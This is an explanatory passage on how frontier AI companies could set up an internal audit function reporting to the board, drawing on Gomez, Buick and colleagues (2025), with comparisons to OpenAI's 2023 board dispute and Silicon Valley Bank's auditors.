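An internal auditor could give an outside board some of the information that OpenAI's directors lacked in 2023. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose a team that can see nearly everything in the company and reports directly to the board. The head of the team would plan what to examine, and the board would approve the plan. The board would then get regular evidence from people whose job was to provide it and rely less on executives who might later change their minds.

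The auditors could check whether tests of a model's dangerous abilities are valid, whether security and monitoring work in practice, and whether the people who approve releases follow the rules. Gomez and colleagues expect the tests of models to give the most direct evidence of danger but to become outdated fastest, because models and methods of attack keep changing. Checks on decision-making are cheaper and last longer. They might have been especially useful at OpenAI, where directors and executives disagreed about what Altman had told them.

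Even insiders may struggle to audit often enough to keep up with new models. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major new models appear about every 110 days, so a yearly audit could miss three releases. They suggest more frequent audits for risks that change quickly, and continuous checks where possible. More frequent audits would take more of the safety and development teams' time.

A company could employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or do both. Internal auditors can see sensitive information with less risk of leaks, but outsiders are usually more independent. Gomez and colleagues favour a combination, in which a chief auditor inside the company works with outside specialists and gives them different levels of access. The leader would still have the final say, as with aviation's confidential reports, but would have to accept people inside the company who answer to someone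 else.

The auditor would also need protection from the chief executive. If the chief executive can dismiss the auditor, set the auditor's budget or decide which records to hand over, the board may hear only what the chief executive wants. Silicon Valley Bank's internal auditors failed to challenge its managers. A board could reduce this risk by hiring the chief auditor itself and meeting them without executives present, but it would still have to act on what it heard.
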